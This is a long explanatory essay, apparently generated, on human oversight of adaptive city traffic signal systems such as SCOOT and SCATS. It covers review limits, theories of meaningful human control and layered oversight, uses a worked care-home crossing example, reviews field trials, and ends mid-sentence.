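# Human oversight of automated city traffic control

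## What a city's traffic control system decides, and how fast

Urban traffic control means running a city's traffic signals as one network, from a central computer and a control room, rather than timing each junction separately. Computers were first used for this in the 1960s, according to *Road Network Operations & Intelligent Transport Systems*, a guide for practitioners from the World Road Association (PIARC). At first, engineers worked out the timings in advance from traffic counts, and the computer applied them by time of day. In many cities, software now calculates the timings from road detector data, a method called adaptive signal control, while control room staff watch the network and adjust the software's settings. Two of the best-known adaptive programs are SCOOT, from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), and SCATS, from the roads authority of New South Wales.

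The traffic signal systems SCOOT and SCATS, which engineers call adaptive, are decades older than the current wave of AI. Like newer AI products, they leave people formally in charge of software that makes far more decisions than anyone could review. They fit poorly with the usual picture of human oversight, in which a person checks a decision before it takes effect.

### The signals at one junction

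At a junction with signals, conflicting streams of traffic take turns. British engineers call each turn a stage: north-south traffic might have one, east-west traffic another, and pedestrians a third. (SCATS engineers say "phase", which British engineers use for the individual streams.) A cycle is one complete run through the stages, and the split is how the stages share the cycle's green time. The offset is the delay between the start of the cycle at one junction and the start at its neighbour. If two junctions are 300 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 kilometres an hour, an offset of about 22 seconds lets cars that leave the first on green reach the second on green. The offset stays constant only if both junctions have the same cycle length, or if one's is a simple fraction of the other's, so a person or a program has to set cycle lengths for whole groups of junctions at once.

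Every signal cycle includes two safety intervals. The intergreen is the gap between one green and the next, and the minimum green is the shortest green a driver can get. In Britain, the intergreen was normally at least five seconds and the minimum green usually at least seven, according to the Traffic Advisory Unit's government leaflet *General Principles of Traffic Control by Light Signals* (2006).

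The simplest way to time the stages is in advance. Fixed-time signals (the US Federal Highway Administration calls them pre-timed) follow a stored plan, often a different one for the morning peak, the evening peak and the night. These plans are only as good as the last traffic survey, and surveys are slow and expensive. Vehicle-actuated signals respond to approaching cars, using a simple rule applied at a single junction. In the common British layout, a wire loop 39 metres before the stop line detects an approaching car and triggers a request for a green light. Once the light is green, each loop a car crosses extends it by a second or two, up to a preset maximum. The signals skip any stage that has not been requested.

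Adaptive control software uses detector readings from many junctions to recalculate cycle, split and offset for groups of junctions together. Some systems pick the best match from a library of plans that engineers prepared, so a person has seen every plan that might be used. Others compute new timings as they run, so nobody sees the timings before they take effect.

### Three layers of control

McCann's *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin* describes the city's network around 2014, when it had more than 750 junctions. At each junction, a computer in a roadside cabinet, called the controller, switches the lamps and can end a green early when traffic is light. Regional computers, each able to run up to 250 junctions, exchange messages with the controllers every second and set the cycle, split and offset. A central computer connects the regional ones, stores the traffic data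 and provides the operators' screens.

The junction controller has more power over safety than the area-wide software. In Britain, nothing outside the controller can shorten the intergreen, and the Traffic Advisory Unit stated that neither a central computer nor a person at a manual control can override the minimum green. According to the University of Leeds, SCOOT has no specific safety features; the controllers prevent conflicting greens. A separate device, the conflict monitor, can shut down a junction's normal signals if conflicting greens appear anyway. The area-wide software therefore mostly decides who waits and for how long, within limits it cannot override.

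The control centre is the top layer of the system, and it often has few staff. It typically has consoles, camera screens and a wall map of the network. SARTSM's *Central Control Systems* (2012), a chapter of the South African signals manual, states that the central computer should be able to run unattended around the clock, all year. One centre in Adelaide controls more than 700 sets of signals, according to AdelaideAZ's *Traffic management centre keeping 24-hour watch and control of movement on Adelaide*. In TRL Software's *Stoke City Council Case Study* (2024), a council user of the SCOOT software calls the work a "one-man operation". The case study is a vendor's brochure about one English city and includes the remark as praise for the software, but it suggests how few people may be watching.

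### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, each with three stages in a 90-second cycle. That makes 3,000 stage changes every 90 seconds, or about 33 a second. Five operators sharing them equally would each have about 0.15 seconds per change, too little time to read the junction's name. To give every change a ten-second look, the city would need about 330 people on shift at all hours.

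The number of junctions is realistic. *Provision for all* (Jackman and Hutt, 2011) reported that London had 2,000 junctions under SCOOT in 2011 and planned to reach 3,000. A newer program, FUSION, is to replace SCOOT there, according to ITS UK's *Yunex Traffic’s Urban Traffic Control solution now live across all of London*. The figure of five operators is an assumption, and a generous one for a city like Stoke.

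A reviewer could sensibly check the choice of timings rather than each stage change, since most stage changes only carry out timings the software has already chosen. SCATS chooses timings for groups of up to about ten junctions, so the same city might have 100 groups, each with a new choice every cycle. That is roughly one choice a second, which gives each of the five operators four and a half seconds per choice. This is more realistic than reviewing every stage change, but it is still too little time, because judging a new split means working out where the queues will go. If the software revised its timings only every five minutes, an interval PIARC gives for one generation of adaptive systems, each operator would have 15 seconds per choice. If the timings came from a handful of stored plans, an engineer could spend a week on each plan.

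How much a person can review depends on how often the city chooses to let the software change signal timings. But less frequent changes make the system less responsive to traffic, and responsiveness is the reason to buy an adaptive system.

The distance between the street and the central computer adds to the delay. In London in 2011, a message between them took about five seconds. Jackman and Hutt explain that this was too slow to hold a green light for a bus arriving in the last few seconds of the green, so engineers programmed the roadside controllers to do it locally. A person in the control room faces the same delay, plus their own reaction time.

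### Where people can still act

People can act on an automated signal system at five points.

1. They can approve a decision beforehand. Dublin's engineers can try a new junction arrangement in a traffic simulation, fed with real SCATS data, before it goes on the street.
2. They can veto a decision live. An operator watching a camera might see a fire engine stuck in a side-road queue just as the green there is about to end, and hold the green.
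3. They can set operating limits, the bounds within which the software then decides alone. In Dublin the cycle usually has a floor of 40 seconds and a ceiling of 120.
4. They can switch the adaptive software off and leave the signals in a fallback, a simpler mode such as a stored timetable. Under SARTSM, a fixed plan that an operator imposes from the console outranks the adaptive one.
5. They can review the results afterwards. A SCATS tool lets Dublin's staff call up the sequence and length of the greens at any junction after the event.

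Approval and live veto are both forms of case-by-case intervention, in which a person looks at an individual decision and can stop it before it takes effect. Given the numbers above, nobody can do this for stage changes across a city or for the timings of a fast adaptive system. Engineers can still approve a stored plan. An operator can still intervene at the junction on the screen, but only at that one junction out of a thousand, and only while watching it.

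Operating limits work however fast the software runs, because people set them in advance and the software stays within them. People can also still switch the software off, but only if someone notices that something is wrong. In Dublin, operators learn of faults by seeing them themselves, from calls by the public, or from alarms that the software raises using criteria people wrote earlier. Review afterwards has no deadline, but it needs a record. The SARTSM manual calls for enough storage to keep at least five years of logs, with the operator's identity recorded against every command. It also provides for a check on operators, in the form of an alarm when an operator's temporary plan has run for some time.

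The International Transport Forum's 2019 report *Governing Transport in the Algorithmic Age* describes a human as "on the loop" when they only review what the software produces, and "out of the loop" when the software runs and adjusts itself after some initial specifications. Both terms apply to an adaptive signal system, whose operators are out of the loop for the next green light but on the loop for the day's congestion. The report suggests that where a comparison favours the algorithm over people, the best arrangement may be to take people out of the decision altogether, or to have them step in only when prompted.

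### One bad decision, or a harmful pattern

Bad signal timing can do several kinds of harm. Vehicles can collide if conflicting streams get green together, or if the intergreen is too short for the junction to clear. An ambulance can lose minutes in a queue. Central systems can set up a "green wave" along its route, usually for five to ten minutes, but someone must have prepared the route beforehand, and a person or an automatic system must trigger it. In gridlock, the queue from one junction reaches back through the junction behind it, so vehicles there can't move even on green. Long waits also lead some pedestrians to cross on red.

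Some of these harms come from a single bad decision. The clearest case is conflicting greens, where the signals go wrong at a specific moment that may be recorded in a log. A person reviewing that decision in time would have known to stop it, but no person can review it that quickly, so the protection has to be a fixed rule in the roadside controller.

Other harms build up from decisions that are each unobjectionable. In the version of SCOOT that Jackman and Hutt described, the software lengthened the cycle across a whole region as traffic grew, without taking pedestrians into account. Pedestrians could cross once per cycle, so a longer cycle meant a longer wait. If they arrive at random and have g seconds in each cycle of C seconds in which to start crossing, their average wait is (C − g)²/2C seconds. When g is 10, the average wait is about 21 seconds for a 60-second cycle and about 50 seconds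 for a 120-second cycle. If the cycle grows from 60 to 120 seconds in four-second steps, each step adds about two seconds to the average wait. An operator could approve every step without seeing a reason to refuse any of them, and so approve a total increase of about 30 seconds.

Jackman and Hutt worked for TRL and were presenting a new version of SCOOT with better provision for pedestrians, so they had a reason to emphasize the old version's failing. But the old version was also their own product, and I see little reason to doubt them about it. Until then, they write, the engineer's main remedy was to constrain the cycle time, which is an operating limit. Review afterwards would not have helped much by itself, because local authorities had no detectors that could count the people waiting. Jackman and Hutt suggest treating the number of people who cross against the signals as one measure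 of failure.

A broken detector can also produce a pattern. At some sites, a sensor keeps all the signals red for longer while the junction clears. If the sensor sticks, every intergreen (the gap between one green and the next) runs to its maximum. Each long red is safe on its own, but the Traffic Advisory Unit warned that over time drivers lose respect for the signals and start to disregard the red. The International Transport Forum adds a hypothetical case in which the pattern is hard to see. Software that reliably detects only cars and trucks gives them the space. Cyclists and pedestrians stay away because the street feels dangerous, and their absence from the data then seems to justify the allocation.

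Case-by-case intervention would not have caught patterns anyway, so losing it matters less for them. Limits and later review are better suited to patterns, provided that someone measures the right thing and has the authority to act on it. Because the system works so fast, people are left to set limits, switch to a fallback and study results. If a person does those three things but never sees the individual decisions, do they still supervise the system closely enough to have what philosophers call meaningful human control, and to answer for the harm when it goes wrong?

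## When supervision without case-by-case intervention counts as control

People who write about automated systems disagree on whether a person controls a system if they set its limits and study its results but never see its individual decisions. They often use the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted a human to remain answerable for what a weapon did. Researchers have since applied the phrase to cars, surgical robots and road traffic, and it has taken on more than one meaning.

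An invented case helps to tell the meanings apart. A main road has a signalled crossing outside a care home. Adaptive software sets the signal cycle for this stretch of road and lengthens it from 60 seconds to 120 when traffic is heavy. Residents have ten seconds in each cycle in which to start crossing, so their average wait grows by about 30 seconds, as in the earlier calculation. Nobody waits longer than 50 seconds on the shorter cycle, but 42% of people wait more than a minute on the longer one. Some residents can't stand that long, and some give up and cross on red. Meanwhile, the traffic keeps moving, every signal works as designed, and an operator is in the control room all day.

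### A real chance to stop the decision

On the strictest view, here called the veto view, nobody controls this network because nobody has a real chance to stop an individual decision before it takes effect. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, quotes the weapons writers Roff and Moyes, who in 2016 asked for "timely human action and a potential for timely intervention".

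Requiring that a person be able to stop each act has considerable advantages. If someone could have stopped an act and let it happen, there is little doubt about whom to ask for an explanation. A person on the spot can also notice something that no engineer thought to write into a rule, such as a resident with a walking frame who is still in the middle of the road. This is probably the right standard for decisions that are rare, grave and hard to undo.

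Requiring case-by-case intervention is a poor test of control in the care home example. Nobody can watch every crossing, and no single signal cycle would look wrong even to someone watching. Under this test, the city lacks control of its signals, which might be true. But the result would be the same whether the network's engineers had capped the cycle at 70 seconds for the residents' sake or had never thought about pedestrians, so the test doesn't help a city choose between the two networks.

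The weapons debate also produced a looser version. Calvert describes a scheme by Amoroso and Tamburrini in which a person may monitor a weapon constantly, make every critical decision, or confine the weapon to an "operational box" and let it act alone inside. The box corresponds to a signal network's operating limits. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reach a similar view from management theory. They reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and use "oversight" mainly for later review and for governance. By these definitions, a cap on signal cycle length is control, and a monthly review of waiting times is oversight. Their example of a system too fast for anyone to watch is a car's fuel injection, which engineers control through limits set beforehand.

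They add, though, that limits are enough on their own only if the designers have specified every situation in which the limits have to apply. The roadside controller's ban on conflicting greens comes close to meeting this condition, since a junction has a short list of forbidden combinations. A limit on waiting times near a care home doesn't meet it, because somebody first has to know that the care home is there.

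Driverless metros show how safely automation can run when its surroundings are tightly controlled. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, counted 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities in 2018. They knew of no major accident caused primarily by a failure of the automation, although they add that data on minor mishaps are thin. But metro builders fence off the tracks and put doors along the platforms, and control room staff monitor the trains continuously. City streets can't be closed off in the same way, because pedestrians need to cross them.

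### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want to avoid a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. They argue that people can have meaningful control of a system that none of them is operating, provided that the system meets two conditions.

Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the place where it works. A good result alone doesn't meet this condition. If waits at the care home are short only because traffic happens to be light, the network isn't tracking the residents' needs, and the waits will grow as soon as the traffic does. A rough check is to ask whether the behaviour would change if the reason did, for example whether the signals would be any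 different a month after the home doubled in size.

Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can and can't do and that they may have to answer for it. That person need not be the operator. Calvert and colleagues mention designers and the staff of a back-up control centre as candidates. A councillor who is willing to take the blame but doesn't know how the software sets the signal cycle doesn't satisfy the condition.

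None of this would be much use to a traffic engineer if "responding to reasons" had no counterpart in software. Calvert and colleagues supply one. In infrastructure, they argue, human reasons enter through the optimisation function, which is the quantity that the software tries to make as small or as large as possible, and through the constraints on it. At the crossing, that might look like this:

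minimise V + wP, with the cycle no longer than M

V is the total delay to vehicles, P is the total delay to pedestrians, and M is the longest cycle allowed. The weight w is the number of seconds of vehicle delay that the city will accept to save a pedestrian one second. In the invented network, w is zero and M is 120. These settings leave out the residents' needs, so the network fails the tracking condition even if traffic runs smoothly. Calvert and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in self-driving cars, where a system can reach its programmed objective and still end up far from what people wanted. They also recommend a safety buffer, because designers never capture human reasons perfectly. For example, a city that could tolerate a 90-second cycle might set M at 80.

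They pay particular attention to how people correct a system from a distance, which they call explicit distal updating. In their example, Tesla made it possible in 2020 to play video games on the central screen while the car was moving, then locked the games again after press criticism and a federal investigation. Mercedes-Benz found a similar fault in its own cars, reported itself and issued a recall. The care home's manager has the same two routes, straight to the traffic engineer or through the newspaper and the council, and neither requires anyone to intervene in individual green lights.

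Most of the chapter is about vehicles. It mentions traffic signals and traffic management centres as parts of the infrastructure but gives no worked example for them, so applying the chapter to a crossing requires a short inference.

Calvert's 2025 paper turns the theory into nine principles for any autonomous system, including tracking and tracing. Calvert also wants designers to distinguish influence close to the operation, such as an operator's, from influence at a distance, such as a regulator's. They should consider the whole system, including its institutions, and apply the theory both when designing a system and when evaluating one already in use. People should be able to improve the system whether they are close to its operation or at a distance, and a broad range of stakeholders should take part in its design and review. The division of work between human and machine should be explicit.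 Calvert adds the last principle, redundancy, because the theory had left out a back-up for when normal control fails.

Calvert drew the principles from the literature on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and from neighbouring ideas such as certification. The paper contains no trial on a working system, and Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture in the framework than tracing. Still, the principles make it fairly easy to say who would have to do what in a signal network:

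| | To meet the tracking condition | To meet the tracing condition |
|---|---|---|
| City | Decide how long a wait is too long, and how much traffic delay is acceptable to prevent it | Name an official who answers for the timings and has the power to change them |
| Vendor | Supply software that can measure, weight and cap pedestrian waits | Tell the city what the software leaves out, and name someone who answers for its design |
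| Engineer | Turn the city's decision into weights and limits, then check the results on the street | Understand what the software will do inside those limits, and accept responsibility for setting them |
| Operator | Pass on complaints and faults that the detectors miss, and use the fallback when necessary | Know which settings are theirs to change, and which are not |

In the invented case, tracking fails at the top of the table because the city never decided how long was too long, so the engineer had nothing to turn into a limit. Tracing might still succeed if an engineer knew that the software left pedestrians out and that the setting was her responsibility. The operator's presence affects neither result.

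Now suppose the city decides that nobody should wait more than a minute. With a ten-second window, that limits the cycle to 70 seconds. The engineer sets this limit, takes responsibility for it and checks the waits every month. The software changes the timings as fast as before, and people still can't veto a green light. But on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, there is now a good case that people control the network.

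### Whether people can do the job

That conclusion assumes that people do what the scheme assigns to them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) disputes this assumption for rules that let a government agency use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Drawing on research into how people work with algorithms, including their tendency to trust a machine too much, Green argues that people can't perform the oversight these rules require.

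The second flaw follows from the first. If the overseer can't do the job, the rule protects nobody, but it still lets the agency adopt a faulty system with a clear conscience. When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to a junior operator, whom other writers compare to a car's crumple zone. At the care home, the city would buy the software on the assurance that "an operator supervises the signals at all times". When the residents complained, the city would blame the operator, who never had a count of the people waiting.

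Green would still let governments use algorithms, but under "institutional oversight", which moves the burden from the operator to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency has to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public then gets to review and approve the justification. For the crossing, the city would have had to show beforehand that its operators notice long pedestrian waits, and it would soon have found that they don't.

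The research that Green relies on deals largely with people who judge or correct an algorithm's individual recommendations. It therefore counts most heavily against the veto view, which gives people that task. It counts less against supervision through limits, because an engineer who sets a maximum cycle length can take a week to decide and try it in a simulator first.

The objection still applies when an engineer sets the limits. If the engineer copied them from the last city and never looked at them again, "an engineer sets the limits" can mean as little as "an operator is watching". Tracing gives some protection because it requires a person to have real understanding, not just be named as responsible. Calvert and colleagues strongly criticize responsibility that exists only on paper, such as that of a driver who has to take over from an automated car without a realistic chance of doing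 so. Manheim and Homewood agree with Green about the burden of proof. They hold that having a human in the loop shows nothing by itself, and that whoever develops or deploys a system has to argue that the supervision is sufficient for the particular risk.

Even an excellent review before adoption can miss later changes, such as a care home that opens three years after the city buys the software. Manheim and Homewood recommend routine re-evaluation, with special care whenever the system's use or surroundings change. Green's scheme seems to need something similar for any system that runs for decades.

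### Whose reasons count

A shorter cycle helps the residents but delays the drivers. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use the road, and each loses three seconds if the cycle goes back to 60 seconds. Twenty people an hour use the crossing, and each saves about 30 seconds. The drivers lose an hour in total, while the pedestrians save ten minutes. Under the formula above, the shorter cycle is better only if w is greater than about six.

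The tracking condition doesn't determine w. A driver's wish to get home and a resident's need to reach the shop are both human reasons, and a network can't fully satisfy both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording adds a slight difficulty because it refers to the people who design and deploy the system, a group that doesn't include the residents.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is one that moves somebody to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of an action whether or not anybody has thought of it. If the traffic department cares only about car journeys, the invented network tracks the department's motivating reasons very well. Veluwenkamp argues that control requires a system to track normative reasons, which would make the residents' frailty count even if no engineer thought of it.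 Veluwenkamp also argues that the theory has to treat some reasons as belonging to particular people if it is to assign responsibility. The care home's manager, for example, has a reason to put her residents first that the city's engineer doesn't share. Anyone applying the theory therefore still has to say whose reasons the signals should follow.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that cases where reasons don't settle what to do cause problems for tracing as well as tracking. An engineer may have no reason to give for choosing a ceiling of 70 seconds over one of 75.

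Defenders have a partial answer in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019), which offers a framework for working out which reasons and which people should play a role in controlling a system. The framework arranges reasons by how close they are to the system's operation. A driver's wish for a particular green light is close, while the council's policy on vulnerable pedestrians is further away and shapes the network's behaviour over a much longer time. A council can use the framework to see where its own policy fits, but not to decide what that policy should be, because the framework doesn't rank reasons by importance.

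I think a better reply is that a theory of control need not also be a theory of fairness. It can leave the choice of w to the council, as long as the council chooses openly and hears from both drivers and residents first. Calvert's principle of broad involvement and Green's public review both support this approach. Even if the reasons don't settle whether 70 seconds or 75 is right, they may still rule out 120. The veto view has the same difficulty, but worse, because an operator deciding whether to cut the main road's green is also choosing between drivers and pedestrians, in a few seconds and perhaps without a policy to follow.

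What the objection does establish is that tracking can't be the whole standard. A network can faithfully track a bad decision.

### Oversight spread over roles and timescales

So far we have mostly looked for one person who controls the network. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as work for several people. Their framework, written partly in response to the EU AI Act, defines it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the task and train people for it. By that definition, nobody oversees waiting times at the care home, however many screens the control room has. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

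They propose at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers stop or change individual outputs, systemic overseers watch the system's behavior over a longer period and redesign or retrain it, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. At the crossing, the real-time overseer might be an operator who takes a call from the care home and shortens the cycle that afternoon. The systemic overseer would be an engineer who finds the long waits in a month of data, and the compliance overseer would be an auditor who checks whether the city has followed its own policy.

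Their example from air traffic control shows how the layers connect. AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of collisions and recommend new flight paths. A controller can accept, modify or override a recommendation, and can temporarily disable a tool that isn't working properly. Supervisors watch several sectors of airspace and split one when the load is too high. Engineers and experienced controllers review logs, replay incidents and look for trends, perhaps every week or month. A change to the system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses it. Compliance staff can demand evidence and suspend a system. If the main systems fail, many organisations have a basic back-up with just enough functions to land every aircraft.

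Air traffic controllers deal with individual aircraft, and early predictions give them time to judge a conflict, so the veto view is a reasonable ideal in their field. Signal operators can't judge each change in a city with 33 stage changes a second, so control there has to come mostly from the systemic layer. But cities can return their signals to a stored timetable, an advantage air traffic control lacks because aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

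The air traffic control example comes from members of the team, who filled in their own template for it and three other fields. They didn't measure whether oversight arranged like this prevents more harm. Their hiring example also showed a risk of sharing oversight, because each of two official overseers might leave the job to the other. Tracing helps here because it requires at least one person who knows that the responsibility is theirs.

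According to Gaube and colleagues, people monitoring a system must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must also be able to act, and an action that addresses the risk must be available. The operator at the care home lacks the right information because no detector counts the people waiting.

### Tests to apply to a real system

These questions combine the practical conditions with tracking, tracing and Green's demand for evidence:

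1. Does anyone find out about the harm early enough to act on it?
2. Does that person have the authority and the skill to change the system, and is there a setting that would fix the problem?
3. When a relevant fact changes, for example because a care home opens, does the system's behaviour change too, either by itself or because someone adjusts it?
4. Has somebody with the authority to do so decided whose delay or risk counts for more, and put the decision on record?
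5. Is there at least one person who understood the system and knew that they would have to answer for it?
6. Is there evidence that the supervision works in practice, such as a limit that someone changed after a complaint?

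## How operators supervise SCOOT and SCATS by setting limits

For more than forty years, traffic engineers have supervised SCOOT and SCATS mainly through settings, so there is a long record of how this works. By 1999 more than 170 towns and cities used SCOOT, according to *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a leaflet for traffic authorities from Britain's Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions. Transport for NSW, which owns SCATS, says the system now runs at more than 60,000 junctions in 200 cities.

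Both programs can change signal timings in small steps. TRL chose continuous small adjustments for SCOOT because earlier responsive systems had switched frequently between whole plans, which often disrupted traffic and worked less well than changing plans at set times. The small adjustments suit the traffic, but an operator rarely sees the software do anything that looks like a decision.

### How SCOOT adjusts the signals

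SCOOT normally needs a detector on every approach, usually at the far end, so it can count vehicles well before they reach the stop line. It uses the counts to predict how the queue will grow and shrink during each cycle, and the resulting delay and number of stops. Three routines, called optimisers, then look for small changes that would improve the result.

The split optimiser runs at every change of stage. It can leave the change where it is or move it one to four seconds earlier or later. The offset optimiser runs once a cycle at each junction and can shift that junction's timings four seconds earlier or later relative to its neighbours'.

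The cycle optimiser sets one cycle length for each region, a group of junctions that have to stay in step. Every five minutes it finds the region's critical junction and tries to keep each stage there at 90% saturation, which means that the arriving traffic is 90% of the most the green could carry. It can lengthen or shorten the cycle by 4, 8 or 16 seconds at a time, and it runs every two and a half minutes when cycle lengths are rising fast.

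These step sizes determine how much time an operator has to object. At its fastest rate, SCOOT can raise a region's cycle from 60 to 120 seconds in a little over ten minutes. In four-second steps at the ordinary interval, the same increase takes more than an hour. Either is enough time for an operator to act, if they know the cycle is rising and have a reason to object.

### How SCATS measures saturation

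SCATS detectors are at the stop line, so they measure how well traffic used the green that has just ended. McCann gives the formula for what SCATS engineers call the degree of saturation:

degree of saturation = (g − (T − nt)) / g

Here g is the green time, T is the total length of the gaps between vehicles, n is the number of vehicles, and t is the average gap at maximum flow. Suppose 14 vehicles cross in a 30-second green, the gaps total 17 seconds, and t is one second. At maximum flow the gaps would have totaled 14 seconds, so three seconds of green were wasted. The degree of saturation is 27/30, or 90%.

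SCATS calculates the ideal gap from the highest flow it has measured in each lane, rather than having operators enter it. It raises an alarm if a day's peak flow falls too far below that maximum.

Every cycle, SCATS uses these figures to choose a new split. It either picks from plans that engineers entered or, in a more flexible mode, tests shifts of 1%, 2% and 3% of the cycle in each direction and adopts the one that gives the lowest saturation on the busiest approach. SCATS also bases cycle length on saturation. In one group of Dublin junctions, engineers had matched 88% saturation to a 100-second cycle and 96% to a 120-second cycle, so 90% saturation gave a 105-second cycle. For offsets, engineers enter one value for short cycles and another for long ones, and SCATS calculates the values in between.

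### What a cap does

For example, a junction might have two approaches and a 60-second cycle, with six seconds used for changeovers. Each approach can discharge 1,800 vehicles per hour of green. Approach A has green for 30 seconds, half the cycle, so it can pass 900 vehicles an hour. It receives 855, which makes it 95% saturated. Approach B has green for 24 seconds, so it can pass 720 vehicles an hour. It receives 504, which makes it 70% saturated.

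Moving four seconds from B to A raises A's capacity to 1,020 and lowers B's to 600, which brings both approaches to about 84%. SCOOT's split optimiser could move the four seconds in one step. SCATS can shift at most 3% of the cycle at a time, so it would move 1.8 seconds in each of the next two cycles and then stop, with A at 85% and B at 82%.

Now suppose an engineer has capped A's green at 32 seconds, perhaps because people were waiting too long to cross A's road. Only two seconds can move from B to A, so A ends up at 89% and B at 76%, and B still has green time that A could have used. The engineer accepted in advance that A would be more crowded, and the cap applies that decision in every cycle, whether or not an operator is there.

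An engineer can get a similar result less visibly with SCATS's calibration factor, which scales the measured saturation of an approach up or down. With a factor of 80%, A's 95% would count as 76%, the software would move only about one second, and A would stay at 91%. Anyone who later checked the junction's maximum greens would find nothing unusual.

### Priorities, alarms and interventions

Many of the other settings determine which traffic gets priority. In SCOOT, an engineer can weight a road so that the software favours, for example, a route with many buses instead of simply minimising total delay. A "congestion importance factor" gives a road more priority when queues build up, and an operator can change it live or on a timetable. Gating holds traffic back on outer roads once a road in a sensitive area reaches a set level of saturation.

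The Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1995), an earlier edition of the same guidance, describes how London has used several of these tools. Gating helped relieve Kingston town centre. Engineers also prepared sets of commands in advance for the recurring queues on the approaches to Trafalgar Square, which particularly helped buses. Gating moves a queue from one group of drivers to another, so whoever sets it up chooses whose delay matters more.

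Dublin's settings contain similar choices. Only main-road approaches can lengthen the cycle. At one junction in McCann's account, the side road was 74% saturated and the main road 71%, but the software used the main road's figure to calculate the cycle and counted the side road's only towards the split. Once the cycle passes a threshold, 100 seconds in McCann's example, every further second goes to the main road. At peak times, staff commonly fix the cycle along a main route with scheduled commands called action lists, so a person has already made one of the software's three decisions. These rules are reasonable for a city that wants to keep its main roads moving, but they are also traffic policy, and few councillors will ever open the configuration screen that contains them.

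In Brown's *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, the traffic engineer Alan Finlay says that a well-configured system in Sydney needs little day-to-day intervention. Operators have to reconsider the settings when the road network changes, for example when a new freeway opens or two-way streets become one-way. Ken McCallum, who helped to program SCATS, sees nothing wrong with overriding the system more directly, by imposing a particular cycle length at a particular hour if staff know from experience that the road needs it.

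Some well-meant settings backfire. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people called for every pedestrian crossing to get a green in every cycle, so that nobody would have to touch a button. McCallum compares this to a lift in which someone has pressed the button for every floor. Brown notes that it can lengthen the cycle and make pedestrians wait longer on average, especially where only one crossing at a junction is busy.

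Most alarms that call for an operator's attention concern equipment. SCOOT's roadside equipment confirms each instruction or reports a fault, and the fault system can pass the report straight to a maintenance contractor when the control room is empty. By 1999 SCOOT also had an add-on that compared live detector data with past data to spot incidents. *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems* (2010), a survey of 45 agencies published by the National Academies in Washington, found that a detector failure set off an alarm at about 53% of the agencies. At 16%, the system kept running as normal and didn't notify anyone.

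None of these alarms would alert an operator to long waits at a pedestrian crossing. Dublin has something similar for buses. When GPS data show buses queueing too long in a chosen zone, a program can change the signals to help them. This relies on buses reporting their positions, which pedestrians don't do.

### What the field tests measured

Cities accept this arrangement because they expect less delay. In British journey-time surveys, delays under SCOOT were 23% lower in Worcester and 30% lower in Southampton than under vehicle-actuated signals. The older signals were not coordinated, so SCOOT looks better in this comparison than it would against a coordinated system.

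The reductions were 12% in Glasgow and 27% on one road in Coventry, compared with good fixed-time plans. The Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions estimated an average of 12% against up-to-date plans and 20% against typical ones. The department funded SCOOT research and wanted more authorities to use the system, so it may have chosen favourable results. Even by its own figures, a good part of SCOOT's advantage over typical plans comes from cities letting those plans go out of date.

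A 1993 trial in Toronto found an average reduction of 14% against the existing plans, and 61% after a baseball game. Toronto's evaluators estimated that updating the fixed plans would take 30 person-years. ITS International reported that London, which was extending SCOOT to 600 more junctions around 2012, got its figure of a 13% cut in delay from computer modelling because street trials cost much more.

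A test in Anaheim, California, is more informative about supervision, because the evaluators studied the organisation as well as the traffic. *Evaluation of the Anaheim Advanced Traffic Control System Field Operational Test* (McNally, Moore and colleagues, 1999) compared SCOOT with the city's existing computer-controlled signals near a stadium and an arena. Observers counted stopped cars at junctions and timed drivers on five routes, one outside the SCOOT area as a control. They covered ten periods before the change to SCOOT and ten after it, with and without special events. To save money and limit disruption, the city used its existing mid-block detectors, although SCOOT normally needs detectors further upstream.

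SCOOT increased junction delays more often than it reduced them. The increases were rarely more than 10%, and the reductions were normally less than 5%. It did well at two junctions that took heavy traffic leaving events.

The worst results had to do with how people had set up the system. At one large junction, delays fell on three of the four approaches but rose by up to 60% on the fourth at peak times, probably because of poorly chosen settings. A quiet junction had very high delays because it had to share a cycle length with busier neighbours. The vendor would normally have left that junction out, but the terms of the project required including it.

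The evaluators also found that some signals dropped out of SCOOT control for part of the test, because communication faults built up until the system isolated a junction. Operators could clear most of the faults by hand, and far fewer signals dropped out once operators learned that they had to do this. By then, faults had spoiled seven of the ten hours of data the evaluators had collected to check SCOOT's model of the traffic.

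The reasons for this were ordinary. The city had no principal traffic engineer while it was installing SCOOT, operators had little training, and the draft policy on when to use the system took effect only at the end of the evaluation.

The results from Anaheim aren't strong evidence against SCOOT itself, because the detectors were non-standard and the existing system was already good by American standards. McNally and colleagues still thought SCOOT was worth pursuing. In the later National Academies survey, Anaheim reported 300 signals, none of them under adaptive control.

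### What happens when adaptive control stops

A signal that drops out of adaptive control doesn't normally go dark, because there are usually several fallbacks before that. The order varies between cities, but it is roughly this:

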